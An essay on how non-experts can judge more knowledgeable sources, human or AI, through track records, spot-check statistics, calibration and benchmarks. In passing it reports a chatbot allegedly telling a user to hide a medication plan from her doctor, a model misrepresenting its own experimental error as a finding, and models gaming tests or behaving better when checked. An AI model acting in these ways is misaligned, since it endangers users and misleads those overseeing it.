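# Checking sources more knowledgeable than oneself

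## What is hard about judging a source that knows more than you do?

The novice/expert problem is whether, and how, people who can't rely on their own opinions about a field can have good reasons to trust someone who claims to know it. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its usual form in 2001, with human experts in mind. It also arises with AI systems, some of which know more about a subject than anyone available to judge them. Here, "source" means the person or machine making the claim. An indirect check tests the source, or how it behaves, instead of verifying the claim itself.

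Joanie and Dave Kraus, a couple in Minnesota, faced this problem as parents. Shortly after their daughter Jorie was born, genome sequencing showed that part of her chromosome 10 was missing, and doctors diagnosed DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. The diagnosis helped the family know what to expect but did not change her prognosis, according to Mayo Clinic, the hospital group that treated her. Its researchers then used AI to look for an existing drug that might compensate for the missing segment, and found clonazepam. Mayo Clinic (2025) describes the software as a "logic programming" platform, which applies set rules to biomedical data, unlike a chatbot. A parent without training in genetics can't work out whether such an answer is right, but can learn what other people did with it. Mayo Clinic reports that before anyone gave Jorie the drug, the laboratory tried it on a sample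 of her skin cells, which responded well. She took her first steps at two, behind a baby walker, according to Delayed Gratification's *A new hope* (2026), a magazine feature on AI and rare diseases.

In *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), published on the Israeli news site ynet, Gueta (2026) reports on a lawsuit against OpenAI that describes a much worse outcome. The parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle allege that she died after following a ChatGPT plan for coming off her epilepsy drug. They also allege that the chatbot instructed her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue it even when she had seizures. OpenAI says that newer versions are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention. To someone without medical training, a sound plan and a lethal one can look equally authoritative. The Krauses had a laboratory and a clinical team that could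 check the answer before it affected the patient, whereas the engineer, on her parents' account, was advised not to involve her doctor.

### Why the novice cannot start from what the novice knows

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether novices can justifiably judge which of two rival experts is more credible without becoming experts themselves. They lack the time, money or ability to do so before they have to decide. Goldman's novices either have no opinions in the field or don't trust their opinions enough to use them to settle the dispute.

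Some philosophers of testimony, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a hearer has some initial reason to believe whatever a speaker asserts, even without knowing anything about the speaker. Goldman does not try to refute this view, but points out that it doesn't help a hearer decide between two speakers who contradict each other. Facts about the speaker can also cancel the initial reason. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The descriptions seem believable until the listener looks and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

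Scientists judging one another have an easier task. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls their method calibration. In direct calibration, a scientist rates a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with the scientist's own opinions. In indirect calibration, the scientist relies on the opinions of third parties whom the scientist has already rated directly. Both methods start from the scientist's own beliefs about the field, and a novice has none to start from. Calibration also goes wrong when the source is much better than the person rating it. Every disagreement then lowers the source's score, even when the source is right and its help would be most useful.

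In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a man who only pretends to be one. The examiner would have to question the man about health and disease, and find out whether what he says is true and his treatments are right. Nobody can do that without knowing medicine, so only a doctor can recognize a doctor, "as craftsmen usually can" recognize others of their own trade.

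Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses gives a reason to doubt Socrates' assumption that the only way to examine a doctor is to examine the medicine. A juror who did not see the crime and has no opinion about who committed it can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Both facts bear on whether to believe the testimony. It is unclear how much evidence of this kind exists for people or machines whose claims rest on knowledge instead of eyesight.

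### Expertise, and the claims a novice can settle

Goldman defines experts in a field as people who hold more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people do, and who have the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. This standard is mostly comparative, but Goldman also requires more than avoiding a few popular errors in a community full of false beliefs. People can mistake someone for an expert. A person may also know all the evidence and every researcher's position and still be largely wrong on the main questions, and Goldman counts such a person as an expert only in a weak sense. That case matters to novices because they can notice fluency about a field more easily than truth.

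In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann objects to this definition. He argues that having few false beliefs is too easy, since a skeptic who suspends judgment on nearly everything has few of them. Requiring both more true beliefs and fewer false ones is too strict, because a specialist who takes a view on thousands of questions may hold more false beliefs than a layperson who never thinks about the subject. Requiring the ability to form many beliefs reliably would avoid both problems. Grundmann then describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who instantly answers anything he asks. Nearly all of Max's mathematical beliefs are true, but he is plainly not a mathematician. Grundmann's preferred definition therefore also requires evidence and the skill to reason from it.

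This seems right as an account of the word "expert". But a novice who only wants correct answers would do as well asking Max as asking the friend, as long as the friend keeps replying. When deciding whom to believe, a novice should look for reliability over a wide range of questions.

How much a novice can check depends on the claims a source makes. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot establish from personal knowledge whether it is true. A statement is exoteric if the novice can establish its truth, either at the time or later. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice doesn't know, while others are easy to understand but still impossible for the novice to assess. For most parents, the claim that clonazepam can compensate for a missing piece of chromosome 10 is esoteric, but the claim that their daughter is walking is exoteric.

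The same statement can be esoteric from one standpoint and exoteric from another. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it is. When esoteric statements become exoteric, a novice can collect a source's track record, which is its past rate of success on questions whose answers are now known.

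Medicine offers many cases in which a novice can check an expert's claim by its results, but those results establish less than they appear to. Joseph Coates had a terminal prognosis from a rare blood disorder when the physician David Fajgenbaum proposed an unconventional drug combination that an AI model had generated. Coates took it, became well enough for a stem cell transplant and is in remission, according to Penn Medicine's *Doctors Told Him He Was Going to Die*. Anyone can see that Coates recovered, but one patient's recovery cannot establish that the drugs were the reason. When Goldman discusses treatments, his novice compares treated systems with untreated ones and observes that the treated ones recover faster.

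### Is the layperson's trust blind?

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, had drawn a sterner lesson from the same gap between layperson and expert. His layperson, B, has not done the inquiry that would supply evidence for some claim p, and may lack the talent ever to do it. B cannot assess the evidence that the expert, A, has gathered, and perhaps cannot understand it. Hardwig thinks B can still rationally believe p, because B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. But B loses the right to overrule A, because even if B raises a good objection, only someone with A's training can tell that it is good. Hardwig concludes that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself."

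Experts are in B's position too. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. The authors were all experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. If this kind of dependence ruled out rational belief, it would rule out much of science.

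Hardwig allows laypeople a few checks on an expert. They can catch the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, and can discount an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome. They can also ask other experts about the first, though this only adds to the experts they depend on. If the best experts disagree, laypeople must suspend judgment or choose on a basis that Hardwig admits is not rational. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig described such trust as "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman notes, simply called it blind.

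Goldman takes calling a layperson's trust in an expert "blind" to imply that the trust cannot be rationally justified, and he rejects that. Novices usually lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion: they do not have all the premises, are badly placed to judge how well those premises support it, and do not know the counterarguments. But they may still have other grounds for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or that one expert has better reasons than another. Goldman does not say that novices always have such grounds, or that they are easy to get.

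The two philosophers are closer than the word "blind" suggests, since the layperson Hardwig described in 1985 already has something very like R\*. They differ over when it can be used. Hardwig thinks it comes largely through other experts and fails when the best of them disagree, but Goldman hopes to use it in that situation.

They also leave open what R\* is evidence of. Hardwig holds that it shows only that A knows the subject and is no evidence for p itself. On his view, the case for p is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) rejects this "no-evidence thesis", and a simple probability calculation supports Almassi. Suppose a source asserts claims of a certain kind with probability 0.9 when they are true and 0.3 when they are false. Its assertion is then three times as probable if the claim is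 true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3), so a novice who began at even odds should move to odds of three to one, a probability of 75%. Hardwig's point does hold for someone who already knows everything A knows, since A's word then adds nothing, but a novice doesn't know all that. An indirect check is useful to the novice to the extent that it helps estimate those two probabilities.

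### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman names five places where a novice might find R\*, without claiming that there are no others:

- The rival experts give arguments for their own views and against each other's, and the novice can watch how each of them copes.
- Other putative experts agree with one side or the other.
- "Meta-experts", people in a position to assess the experts themselves, rate them, either directly or through degrees and professional accreditation.
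- One expert may have interests or biases that distort judgment; in a study of research on cancer drugs that Goldman cites, 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors.
- Each expert has a track record of past success or failure.

Goldman thinks the last of these may be the novice's best evidence, and calls the overall result "a cause for neither elation nor gloom." Others are less hopeful, and the philosopher Neil Levy has argued against having novices check experts at all.

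### What changes when the source is an AI system

Goldman's definition refers to beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have any. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that this need not matter. Some systems already do for their users what a human authority does, and in certain areas do it more accurately, so Lange counts them as "artificial epistemic authorities" because of their position and reliability. The novice's question then applies to AI systems almost unchanged, but the evidence for answering it is different.

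Goldman's novice can compare two experts and draw on their profession's assessments of them. An AI system that surpasses every human in some field may have no rival to contradict it, and there is no human meta-expert above it to rate it, so even professors become novices. One risk of AI-dominated research listed in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is that critical review of AI work by human peers becomes obsolete. Even within one profession, AI surpasses people at some tasks before others. AI is now very good at diagnosis while doctors are still better at weighing treatments, according to The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), so a physician may be better than the system at one question about a patient and worse at the next.

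Agreement among copies of an AI model is also weaker evidence than agreement among human doctors, who at least went to different schools and saw different patients. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. "Intellectually speaking", they are clones, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Copies of an AI model are clones in a more literal sense. They share the same training, so an error it put into one copy is likely to be in all of them.

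Novices can test AI systems more easily than they can test human experts. Goldman remarks that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up the expert witnesses' track records. The developer of an AI system can ask it ten thousand questions with known answers overnight, then reword them and ask a copy that has no memory of the first round. Developers can also retrain a system that does badly. But the old test results then describe a somewhat different system, and a system trained to pass a test may learn to pass it without becoming more reliable.

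Lange adds that AI systems are opaque, can improve much faster than a person can, and lack the usual signs of failure, such as hesitation and self-doubt. The last claim is too strong for chatbots, since they often hedge and many write out their reasoning. But a novice does not know whether a chatbot is more likely to be wrong when it hedges, as a person often is. Lange also suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest because they work free of social and economic pressure. The companies that build and sell them do face that pressure, so Goldman's question about interests still applies to those companies.

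Computer scientists study the same difficulty from the developer's side in research on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a given task. The research aims to let a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reliably decide whether a stronger source is right.

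## What can a track record of checkable answers establish?

A track record may be the novice's best evidence about a source, but keeping one seems to require the knowledge that novices lack. To score a chemist's past answers, someone has to know which were right. Goldman raises this objection to his own proposal, because scoring looks just like Kitcher's direct calibration, which novices can't do. Novices could perhaps score only the exoteric claims, which anyone can settle, but such claims hardly seem to belong to a field of expertise.

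Goldman answers that esoteric claims can become exoteric, as the eclipse prediction will. Repairs offer more frequent tests than eclipses. Untrained people often can't say what will fix a broken car, a faulty air conditioner or a sick body, but they can watch someone else apply a treatment and see whether it works. If the same person succeeds repeatedly, a novice can infer that this person has information or a method that the novice lacks, without learning what it is.

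Goldman extends this to people whose records the novice never sees. People trained by proven experts probably have similar knowledge, and proven experts can also vouch for colleagues. Goldman admits that some experts are better than others at passing on what they know, so the inference gets weaker at each step.

### Ruling out luck

A correct answer is better evidence of expertise when there were more ways to be wrong. Someone who tosses a coin to answer ten yes/no questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. Someone who picks at random from 10,000 medicines, only one of which works, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, so that single success is stronger evidence against luck than ten correct yes/no answers. Goldman's most extreme case is the moon landing, where engineers had to find a series of steps that worked among indefinitely many that did not.

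The figure for medicines is generous, because nobody picks a medicine at random. A layperson with a search engine could probably narrow the list to 20 candidates, and a guess among those would be right one time in 20. Luck also matters more when many sources compete for attention. If 1,024 people answer the ten yes/no questions by tossing coins, on average one will have a perfect record, and novices are most likely to hear about that person.

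Doing better than a coin flip is also a low standard. A source that is wrong about 20% of the time will still get ten answers in a row right about one time in nine. Before relying on a source, a novice needs some idea of how often it is wrong.

### How many clean checks are enough?

A spot-check means verifying a sample of a source's claims in order to judge the rest. Suppose a novice picks n claims at random, verifies them all and finds no errors. If the source's true error rate is e, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which this probability falls to 5%:

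e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

If a source answers ten checked questions without error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 26%. The bound falls to about 5% after 60 correct answers and about 1% after 300. A single error among the 60 would raise the bound to about 8%.

A bound of 5% means that a source with a higher error rate would pass the same check less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 5%, because that chance also depends on what the novice had reason to believe beforehand. For a novice who began by treating all error rates as equally likely, the chance is about 95%. Someone who had good reason to suspect fraud should be less confident after the same 60 clean checks.

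A source that gets 1% of its claims wrong has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a document with 100 claims. To show that a source gets fewer than one drug dose in 10,000 wrong, a hospital would need to check about 30,000 doses and find no errors.

The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- **Random choice.** The claims in the sample must come at random from the whole set that the novice wants to judge. A source that chooses which of its answers to show can look much better than it is. The opposite can happen too: the philosopher Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, points out that a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than a less able colleague. Claims that never become checkable can't enter the sample at all, so the bound does not cover them without a further argument.
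- **Independent errors.** Suppose a source is either right or wrong about everything within a topic. Sixty clean checks spread over six topics are then worth only six, and the bound rises from 5% to 39%.
- **Correct checking.** If the checker notices only half of the errors, 60 clean checks give a bound of almost 10% instead of 5%. Professional testers make mistakes too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which documents how this firm tests AI models, mentions ambiguous and erroneous questions that the firm had to update in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Another AI model grades the answers, which adds a further possible source of error.

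A source that recognizes when someone is checking, and takes more care only then, would also make the bound worthless.

### Confidence and guessing

Sources also differ in how sure they are of their answers, and a record that counts only right and wrong answers leaves this out. Statisticians call a source well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Kitcher uses "calibration" differently, for a method of rating colleagues. The Brier score measures how close a source's stated probabilities come to what happens. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better.

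Three mechanics each predict whether ten repairs will last a year, and seven of the repairs do. The first mechanic gives every repair a 70% chance, for an average squared error of 0.21 (seven errors of 0.09 and three of 0.49). The second is certain that every repair will last, for an average of 0.30. If a customer counts only right and wrong answers, these two have the same record, seven out of ten. The third gives a 90% chance to the seven repairs that last and 10% to the three that fail, for an average of 0.01. The first mechanic is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good repair from a bad one, so calibration alone isn't enough to judge a mechanic either.

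The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a source thinks a claim has probability p but states q, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is lowest when q equals p. Plain accuracy does not reward honesty in this way, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know." Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers encourages AI models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question.

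AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and models may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right; the rest are partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 50% gave wrong answers to half of the questions it did not get right, which does not mean that half of all its answers were false.

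In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The firm also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures are enough to work out how often a model is right when it commits itself to an answer, leaving partial answers aside:

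| Model | Right | Wrong | Right when it commits to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 76% |

The order of the models in the last column is the reverse of their order in the first. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced with version 5.2, knew the most but was the least reliable when it gave an answer. Its net score was 46, the same as Argon's, so the net score hides this difference. A user who can easily check each answer may prefer the model that knows more, but a novice who can't check them would do better with Argon. The percentages would be different for everyday questions because the firm removed questions that had become too easy for the models.

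Records of AI models also go out of date quickly. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier.

Who keeps the record also matters. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and within hours the company changed it to 2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found the change by comparing archived copies of the page. OpenAI told the magazine that it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. OpenAI's figure and the 50% from Artificial Analysis come from different tests and are not comparable, but a novice who saw only the first would get a very different impression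 of the model from one who saw only the second.

Without a track record, people judge an AI advisor by what they expect of AI. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave participants transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. Participants guessed which one it was, with a one-in-three chance of being right at random, then saw an AI advisor's guess and could switch to it. When the advisor was right only 20% of the time and participants did not know this, they relied on it so much that they did worse than on their own. Telling them its accuracy prevented this. When the advisor was right 60% of the time, participants improved whether or not they knew its accuracy.

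The experiment probably makes disclosure look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the weak advisor was right in exactly one case out of five, whereas a real track record only gives an estimate for the next case. A bad record can still be informative. If an advisor picks the right contestant 20% of the time, each of the other two has on average a 40% chance of being right, so a participant should choose between those two.

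### When scientists follow the best scorers

Huang uses a computer simulation to argue that track records can mislead a scientific community even when every member has perfect access to correctly scored records. Most discussions of track records assume that the difficulty is in obtaining or scoring them.

The simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round for 100 rounds and updates on the result, with random errors that are larger for some scientists than for others. They also predict the tosses, and everyone can see everyone else's average Brier score. Huang inverts the score so that higher is better. A forecast of 30% heads scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails.

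In the baseline version, the scientists rank one another but form their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the testimony version, they combine their own results with the average opinion of the top scorers, whose toss results they don't see. The weight they give to others' opinions varies at random, and so does the share of the group they consult, from the top 5% to the top half.

Following the top scorers made the group's beliefs less accurate on average than when everyone worked alone. It also made recognition a worse guide to accuracy. Averaged over 600 runs, how much the others relied on a scientist correlated much more weakly with the accuracy of that scientist's beliefs than in the baseline.

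Huang's explanation is premature convergence. After a few tosses, some scientists have high scores by luck, and their mistaken opinions spread because everyone can see the scores. The group's opinions then become so similar that further tosses hardly separate better scientists from worse ones. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecast of 72% scores on average only 0.0004 points per toss worse than the perfect forecast, and luck hides that difference for thousands of tosses.

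To test this explanation, Huang removed each cause in turn. When the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, accuracy improved greatly. Recognition tracked accuracy as closely as in the baseline at first, but less closely once opinions began to converge. When half of the scientists chose their informants at random, the improvement was smaller, because some of them were now listening to poor scorers.

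The result depends on how Huang set up the model. The scientists see all the scores at once, can't ask for the evidence behind an opinion, and never change how many colleagues they consult. Huang contrasts this with a more optimistic model by the philosophers Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which agents slowly learn whom to consult and how many people to ask, and see only the results of those they have asked. In that model, the most reliable agents end up studying the world directly while the others listen to them. Huang thinks real science probably lies between the two. Huang also suggests that early fame may explain why psychologists kept building on studies of priming (the influence of subtle cues on behavior) that later failed to replicate, but calls the parallel imperfect.

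Huang's scientists all toss the coin themselves, even if they then ignore the result, so none of them is a complete novice. A novice who only compares scores from outside does not cause the convergence but can still be misled by it. If the novice asks the group's most acclaimed scientist, that scientist may owe the acclaim to a few lucky tosses at the start.

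## Does reliability on checkable claims carry over to uncheckable ones?

Croesus, who ruled Lydia in what is now western Turkey, tested seven oracles before seeking advice on whether to attack the Persians. The oracles were shrines where people believed a god answered questions. The Greek historian Herodotus describes the test in the first book of the *Histories*. Croesus sent an envoy to each oracle to ask, on the hundredth day after leaving, what he was doing. On that day he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid, because he thought nobody could guess it. The priestess at Delphi replied that she smelled tortoise and lamb boiling in bronze, which convinced him. He also believed that the oracle of Amphiaraus had answered correctly, though Herodotus found no record of its reply.

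Croesus then asked both oracles about the war. According to Herodotus, both replied that if he sent an army against the Persians he would destroy a great empire, and both advised him to befriend the most powerful Greeks. Croesus attacked the Persians and lost his own empire. When he complained, the priestess told him he should have asked which empire the god meant.

The test was good for ruling out luck, since there were countless wrong answers. But it asked about something happening at that moment, so an oracle with a well-placed informer at court could have passed it without knowing anything about future wars. Unlike the test answer, Delphi's reply about the war also had two possible meanings. That reply was true, so Croesus was right about the oracle's accuracy but wrong to assume that he would understand its answers. His mistake was natural, since the advice about allies makes the reply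 seem to refer clearly to Persia, as the commentary *Inquiries to Delphi and to Amphiaraus* points out.

### What the checked claims leave open

The error bound for spot-checks requires a random sample, and checkable claims are not a random sample of all claims. The bound therefore doesn't justify expecting a source that has been right whenever we could check to be right when we can't, though people often reason this way, as Croesus did. Checkable claims tend to be more precise and to concern things that are closer or happen sooner. Sources also get more practice at them. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but a historian who explains why an empire fell may never find out.

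Suppose a source makes 1,000 claims. A novice can check 200 of them and finds that 98%, or 196, are right. If the other 800 are all wrong, the source's overall accuracy is 19.6%. If they are all right, it is 99.6%. The checks are consistent with both figures and with everything in between. In general, if a novice can check a share c of the claims and a share a of those are right, overall accuracy lies between

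c × a and c × a + (1 − c).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − c, the share of claims that nobody has checked, so a better record on the 200 checked claims doesn't narrow it. Even if all 200 were right, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Overall accuracy also makes the novice's position look better than it is, because the novice needs the source mainly for the other 800 claims, and accuracy on those could be anything from 0% to 100%.

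To narrow the range, the novice has to assume that the source is about as accurate on the unchecked claims as on the checked ones. If its accuracy on the unchecked claims is at most 10 percentage points lower, at least 88% of them are right and overall accuracy is at least 90%. If it could be 30 points lower, overall accuracy could be as low as 74%. The novice can't tell from the 200 checks which assumption is correct, and so needs some other reason to accept one.

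### Reasons to expect similar accuracy

Reliability on checkable claims can carry over to uncheckable ones because the source uses the same method for both. A laboratory can test a dating technique on wood whose age is known from tree rings, then use it on wood of unknown age. The chemistry is the same, so success with the first is good evidence about the second, at least for wood of similar age and condition. It is harder to establish that a person or an AI model is using the same method for both kinds of claim. A chatbot may recall the answer to a famous problem from its training data but have to work out the answer to a new one, and a novice who sees only the two answers can't tell which one was recalled.

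A novice might also notice that the source's accuracy falls gradually as questions get harder. If accuracy is 99% on easy questions, 97% on moderate ones and 94% on hard ones, it probably won't drop to 20% on slightly harder ones. To use this pattern, the novice has to know how hard the uncheckable questions are for the source and assume that accuracy doesn't drop suddenly just beyond the hardest questions with known answers.

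Claims that unexpectedly become checkable are better evidence of a source's reliability on uncheckable claims than claims the source knew someone would check. Suppose a historian writes an account of a secret negotiation, and 30 years later the government opens some of the files. The historian could not have known which sentences the files would confirm or refute, so could not have taken extra care over them. But the files must have become available for reasons unrelated to whether the historian was right. Checks on radiologists often don't meet this condition. Surgeons find out whether a radiologist was right about a tumor when they operate, but they operate mostly on patients whose scans looked bad, so they learn much more about the radiologist's false alarms than about the tumors the radiologist missed.

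People in a checkable field may depend on results from an uncheckable one. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of particle physics in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. Most people can't tell good particle physics from bad, but they can tell that nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs work. The engineers who build them rely on particle physicists, so the engineers' success is evidence that the physicists know what they are doing. Nguyen takes this from Kitcher's indirect calibration, but the layperson starts from a working reactor instead of personal opinions about the field. The evidence is strongest for the parts of physics that the engineers use, and a working reactor is little evidence for theories about the first instant of the universe.

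### Cognitive islands

Nguyen sorts fields by how well outsiders can test them. A field is "obvious" if it produces results that an average adult can judge. For example, anyone can test a supposed expert axe-thrower by asking them to hit a target. Few people understand what aeronautical engineers write, but their field also counts as obvious because planes rarely crash. That safety record gives outsiders a reason to trust the profession as a whole, and therefore its licenses and peer review. Obviousness comes in degrees. Checking an accountant's work, for example, may take some algebra.

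A field is "subtle" if outsiders have no such test. Nguyen's examples include number theory, abstract expressionist painting and particle physics. A subtle field can still have links to an obvious one, as particle physics does. A subtle field with no such links is isolated, and Nguyen calls it a "cognitive island". Only people who already have some expertise in such a field can recognize its experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples, and mentions philosophy and macroeconomics as possible ones, but doesn't try to prove that any field is a perfect island. Some fields may only come close. The philosopher Elijah Millgram blames the mortgage crash partly on how hard it was for outsiders to check high-end finance, and Nguyen suggests calling such a field a "cognitive swamp".

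The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that expert moral advice is useless because only people with moral expertise can recognize an expert, and they don't need the advice. Nguyen replies that most people have partial moral expertise. In one of Nguyen's cases, the narrator has good moral judgment in general but often fails to see when a joke is racially offensive. His friend Jed has judged well on the moral questions the narrator can assess, so when Jed calls a Halloween costume insensitive, the narrator believes him without seeing the problem. This inference from checkable claims to an uncheckable one works only if good judgment in one part of morality tends to go with good judgment in another.

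Someone with partial expertise can recognize even a superior. If an academic adviser's arguments keep changing a student's mind, and the student's earlier views then look naive, the student has reason to think that the adviser knows more. A complete novice has no earlier views to compare, and Nguyen accepts that Cholbi's argument succeeds for such people. The novices in Goldman's problem are in that position, so on a cognitive island they have no starting point for recognizing experts.

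People with some opinions of their own face a different danger, which Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. They rely on experts to check and reinforce their beliefs, but use those same beliefs to choose the experts, and they have no independent way to discover their mistakes. People with poor judgment therefore tend to pick advisers who make it worse. Nguyen's examples include selfish people who find their own views stated clearly and convincingly in the works of Ayn Rand, a novelist who praised self-interest, and come to treat them as holy writ.

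For example, suppose a woman answers 70% of the yes/no questions in some field correctly and chooses the adviser who agrees with her most often. One adviser is right 90% of the time and the other 10%, and their errors are unrelated to hers. She will agree with the first on 66% of questions (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and with the second on 34%, so she picks the better adviser and raises her accuracy to 90% by deferring. For a man who answers only 30% of the questions correctly, the two agreement rates are reversed, so he picks the worse adviser and his accuracy falls to 10%. Someone who just guesses agrees with each adviser half of the time and can't tell which is better.

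This can happen even if the man is neither lazy nor dishonest. The communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella studied right-wing media audiences whose broadcasters worked to turn them against other sources. Nguyen's echo chamber can form without such effort. In medicine or car repair, the man would eventually notice if his adviser's treatments or repairs failed, but on a cognitive island he has no such results to check. Society can't settle the matter by certifying experts either, because people with different moral views would disagree about whom to certify.

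One remedy Nguyen considers is to stop filtering sources and listen to everyone. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, listening to everyone spread true beliefs only if confident people were also more likely to be right. Without that assumption, it spread whatever beliefs people held most firmly. Nguyen concludes that runaway echo chambers are inevitable on cognitive islands. This seems too strong for people who are right more often than wrong, since the same process improves their beliefs. But they can't confirm that they are in that group.

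### AI models that tie on benchmarks but not at work

Researchers can't measure how accurate a source is on claims that nobody can check, but they can measure its accuracy on claims that are hard to check, such as those that an expert can mark but a computer program can't. If a good record on automatically marked questions doesn't carry over to these, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to claims that even experts can't check.

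Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. Their work was graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and Fable averaged 82% while Astra averaged 65%. Someone who had seen only the index would have had no reason to expect that 17-point gap. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

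In an earlier report, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that each task is graded against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. An output that scored 65% met 65% of these requirements, and Epoch would still have rejected it or sent it back for revision. The previous versions of the two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead on the benchmark index, with 166 to Fable's 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If the scores in the two reports are comparable, Fable improved a great deal at Epoch's work between versions and Astra did not, although Astra's lead on the index shrank by only about two points.

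Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Benchmarks mostly contain clearly defined tasks because they are easier to grade. In one open-ended task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and capped their output at so short a length that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup. A reader who knew little about such experiments would probably have believed it.

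Epoch's tasks come from a single organization, and models rank differently on other tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a test of 206 professional tasks in 11 areas, including law, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on this test, although they call the model bad at software engineering. So Fable's lead at Epoch does not show that Fable is better at professional work in general. Rankings can change even between two fields whose answers programs can mark. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but only 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

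### Does training on marked questions help with the rest?

The way AI models are trained tends to make them better at checkable tasks. Developers improve them through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes high-reward answers more likely. This is easiest when a program can check whether an answer is right. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics, code and reasoning. No program can check in the same way whether an essay is good, and models trained without such a check tend to write fluently but badly.

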